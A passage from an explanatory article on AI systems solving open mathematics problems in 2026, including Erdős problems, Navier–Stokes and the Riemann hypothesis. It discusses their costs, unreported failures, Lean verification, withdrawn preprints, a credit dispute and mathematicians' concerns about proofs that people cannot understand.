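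Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, mostly with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. One was the first problem on Bloom's website, which concerns sets of positive whole numbers where adding up different choices of members always gives different totals. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts, at a cost of $405 and $1,384.

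No successful attempt on any of the five problems cost more than that. But all the attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. A company that published only its successes could truthfully have reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

### How such a system finds a proof

A language model writes an argument one token at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different attempt every time. This makes it useful to run many attempts side by side. If one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. The method fails if the model has no chance of finding the idea, or if nobody can pick out the correct attempt from hundreds of wrong ones.

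The Navier–Stokes result came from a more organised search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The institute accepts a proof that flows always stay smooth or an example of one that breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search:

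1. On 1 September OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem. An agent here is a copy of a model that can run code, look things up and send messages to other agents. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to make one break down.
2. About 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They found a flow that breaks down after roughly 50 hours.
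3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents over from the others and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They then used Codex, a programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

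The flow is a vortex that becomes longer and thinner as it spins faster and faster. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the proof doesn't cover a fluid without one.

Agents can also criticise each other's work, as when one copy of a model looks for gaps in another copy's proof. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages. But a copy may overlook the same mistake as the author because both had the same training, and checking the proof in Lean is much stricter.

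Formalising a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. The unit distance proof is 18 pages long, and its Lean version has 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that the 18-page proof could cite a known deep theorem, while the Lean version had to prove that theorem because it was not in Lean's library. Some of the models in Epoch AI's test might therefore have found correct ideas but run out of money before they could formalise them.

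The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof. Reading them at 250 words a minute without stopping would take more than 700 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates $6–10 million, based on the public price of OpenAI's best available model, and $15–20 million for the work on all the problems together. The actual cost of running the internal model may be quite different. Still, 88 hours is very fast for a question that mathematicians had been asking for about 90 years.

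Other successes needed much less organisation. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in its 6 October release came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce the results.

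A single mathematician and a model worked together on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises Levent Alpöge's timeline. He started in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches, made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November by combining existing methods, and reached a more general version of the hypothesis the next day. He steered the research, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

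The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading it at two seconds per line would take almost five years of full-time work. Sutherland ran two independently written checking programs on it, and one accepted it after about 28 minutes, the other after a little over three minutes. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that the statement it proves is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers the Lean community used come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect argument.

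### How much did people contribute?

AI systems learn from what mathematicians have written, so none of these results is the work of machines alone. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain, which was very different from what most experts were trying. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at EPFL, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

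Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were using AI tools, including OpenAI's, to pursue the same strategy. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that a fluid without viscosity can break down when a force acts on it. OpenAI admits it started its own search after hearing a rumour about their work. Buckmaster suspects the company or its agents knew more than a rumour. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

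If the agents did have a hint, the 88 hours would be a less impressive measure of their speed. Knowing which of many approaches works can save a mathematician years. Even a true rumour that a problem has been solved helps, because mathematicians then know that a solution exists and that current methods are enough to find it.

### What the failures show

Companies have published much less about their failures than about their successes. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten solutions, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems "without success", but he didn't say how many (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The $2,000 therefore covers the successful attempts but not the failed ones. Epoch AI designs fixed sets of problems partly to supply what its *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator",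 the number of problems tried.

Hindustan Times (2026) reports that, for the October release, OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and they solved 372, or roughly 9 per cent. The average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, so all 372 would have taken the equivalent of about 1,100 hours.

We can't treat 9 per cent as the share of open mathematics that the model could solve. Someone selected the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI hasn't said which ones its agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't judge how hard the list was. Some of the 372 are only partial solutions. The list could also include only precisely stated questions, and many of the things mathematicians want to know haven't been stated precisely yet.

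The list may also have suited the model because the model generated some of the questions itself, and these might well have been ones within its reach. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had generated them. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

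The success rate on Bloom's 68 problems doesn't generalise to all of mathematics either. He picked them for their importance, they come from the areas that interested Erdős, and the models had to write every proof in Lean on a small budget. Astra's 3 per cent and the later model's 9 per cent measure different things, but both suggest that, in the autumn of 2026, an AI system would usually fail on an open problem that people cared about.

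A failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond machines, though. Astra used up its $300 budget on Erdős's problem about sums without solving it, then later solved it for $405. In July Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, tried GPT-5.5 on a question about quantum games that he had left open in 2016, and it made little progress. A month later Astra's solution to that question was one of the ten. In August The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) described the Millennium problems as no more within AI's reach than people's. If the proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis stand, AI has since solved two of the six that were still open.

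Some of the 3,600 or so problems that OpenAI's agents didn't solve may have only very long proofs or be independent of the usual axioms, but the failures can't show which ones.

Unchecked proofs also contain mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) less than a day after the October release. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. One of them concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI revised 14 more papers, and outside experts later found further errors.

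Most of the 722 manuscripts had hardly been read, so the fact that only three were withdrawn is weak evidence of a low error rate. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 papers near his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, up from about a third at the start. Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious mistakes. A release on this scale shifts work from finding proofs to checking them, and people still have to do much of the checking.

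### Answers without understanding

Suppose that all the proofs are correct. Many mathematicians would still say that the most important part of the work remains to be done.

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave the classic version of this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He argued that a mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do that. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The first proof, in 1976, used a computer to check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought people argued about the proof because it didn't help them see why the theorem was true, and that the arguments had little to do with whether it was true.

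Thurston had also seen that solving problems too quickly could hurt a field. Early in his career he proved many impressive theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students not to enter it, because they assumed he would soon solve its remaining problems. He came to think that he had given people the answers without the ways of thinking that had produced them. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time teaching others how he thought about them. He proved fewer theorems himself, but the subject flourished.

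The Navier–Stokes proof resembles his first experience. Mathematicians generally believe it, because the Lean version passed its checks, but they have found it hard to learn anything from its 166 pages. "As of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR two weeks after its release. He complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, although he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to get any human understanding from it.

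*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) discusses Astra's answer to a question that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a student. The question was how likely two players are to win many copies of a game at once if they share quantum particles but can't talk to each other. In 2016 Yuen had proved that the chance falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen presumed that the proof was right, and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he couldn't see why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it could prove. The paper presenting the proof explained the routine preparation at length and then introduced the crucial idea without comment. There was also a Lean proof, but Yuen wrote that it "doesn't give me any understanding".

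After the Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published an open letter, which more than 8,000 other mathematicians later signed. According to Hindustan Times, its main complaint is that AI companies use open problems as tests for their models. A famous problem attracts people to a subject, and their attempts often produce new methods and questions. If a machine supplies an opaque answer first, people may abandon the subject before those methods and questions emerge.

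Tao had hoped that AI would help mathematicians as the microscope helped biologists. In Free Press Journal, he objects that companies use it to produce answers without insight into why a method works, and that they rarely publish failed approaches, even though dead ends often lead to later discoveries. He also worries that people will stop sharing unfinished ideas if a company might use them to finish the problem first. That fear seems reasonable after what happened to Buckmaster and Alpöge, whether or not OpenAI's agents ever saw their work.

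The October release divided mathematicians further. In a statement that Tao shared, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the papers as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era and rated it above the Navier–Stokes proof.

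A machine proof can teach people something. A week after the unit distance result, mathematicians had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's list of papers that build on the result includes one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues on the sum-product conjecture. Adding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in pairs, with repeats allowed, gives 7 different sums, while multiplying them in pairs gives 9 different products. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 10 sums but only 7 products. The conjecture is that any large set of n numbers has almost n² different sums or almost n² different products. Bloom and his colleagues showed that this is false for real numbers.

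People can learn from a machine's proof, at least when it is 18 pages long and nine experts have written a guide to it. Experts had less help with the Navier–Stokes proof, which was much longer and which OpenAI announced only three days after its agents found it. Better writing could remove part of the difficulty of understanding these proofs. It is less clear what to do when results arrive faster than anyone can read them, a situation Tao calls proof overload.

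### Could a machine choose the questions and explain the answers?

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects mathematicians to keep supplying new theories and ideas while AI handles the technical details, though he accepts that the line between the two will move. The Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many mathematicians share his view, and that some argue AI won't be good at building theories, meaning new definitions and frameworks.

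Tsimerman disagrees and feels confident that AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do now. He points out that people first said language models could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that they could win school competitions but would never do research. Tsimerman had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, so he has a professional interest in the subject, though he was also forecasting the end of his old profession in its present form. His argument is a good reason to distrust any claim that a particular skill is out of reach, but it doesn't show when AI will acquire that skill.

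Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is less certain. Twice he spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement he said that a "flickering dream" of a human role in mathematics had survived. But Mint's *Why should we care that AI is suddenly insanely good at math?* also quotes him as guessing that a model that could do this could do many other things. He didn't want to say whether it was all over. In 2000 he predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of research, but warned that it probably wouldn't last long.

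AI systems can pose questions, and the October release may include some that a model posed. It is harder to say whether the questions are good. A model can practise writing proofs because Lean checks its attempts, but no program can check whether a question is good. Hairer told Hindustan Times that we eventually measure a problem's importance by the new avenues it opens and the light its proof sheds on other problems, and that can take decades. A machine could learn to predict which questions will lead to many others, much as an experienced mathematician does. But mathematicians also choose questions because they find them beautiful or want to know the answer, and predicting better wouldn't make a machine right about what people should care about.

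The automated provers given Boolos's curious inference found the short proof by themselves, but only after people had supplied the right definitions. The systems of 2026 are far stronger. According to Alpöge, Claude supplied important ideas for combining existing methods into a new proof, which is more than filling in details. Other mathematicians have not yet taken up a new framework from that proof, and it is too early to know whether it contains one.

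Explanation may be an easier skill to test, because we can check whether someone who has heard an explanation can then solve a related problem. ChatGPT did badly by that standard with Yuen, who spent an hour asking it why the quantum proof worked and got a frustrating mixture of jargon from three fields. Nothing in complexity theory or logic prevents a machine from explaining better than that, and a patient tutor with knowledge of every field could explain things better than most mathematicians.

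Students need time to learn mathematics, even with a very good tutor. Yuen values the years he spent on his problem because he learned a lot of mathematics and found out that he could solve hard problems. Gowers mainly fears that if fewer people spend those years, the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two while no community remains that really understands it. If solving mathematics means that people understand it, a faster machine can remove only some of the delay.

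The Riemann hypothesis will be an important test. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof and that researchers are working on shorter explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the computer checks, has released a draft guide to the methods. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute will consider awarding the prize only after a qualifying outlet has published a solution, two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

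### New questions

Settling a mathematical question usually raises more. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately confirms many theorems that people had proved by assuming it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects that a proof people understood would also be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Alpöge's proof covers the functions that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The same question remains open for much wider families of functions. The September proof also leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it.

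The unit distance problem has changed in a similar way. Mathematicians used to ask whether Erdős's conjecture was true. Now that they know it is false, they ask how fast the number of unit-distance pairs can grow. Sawin's version of the result shows that the exponent can be at least 1.014. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that it can't exceed 4/3.
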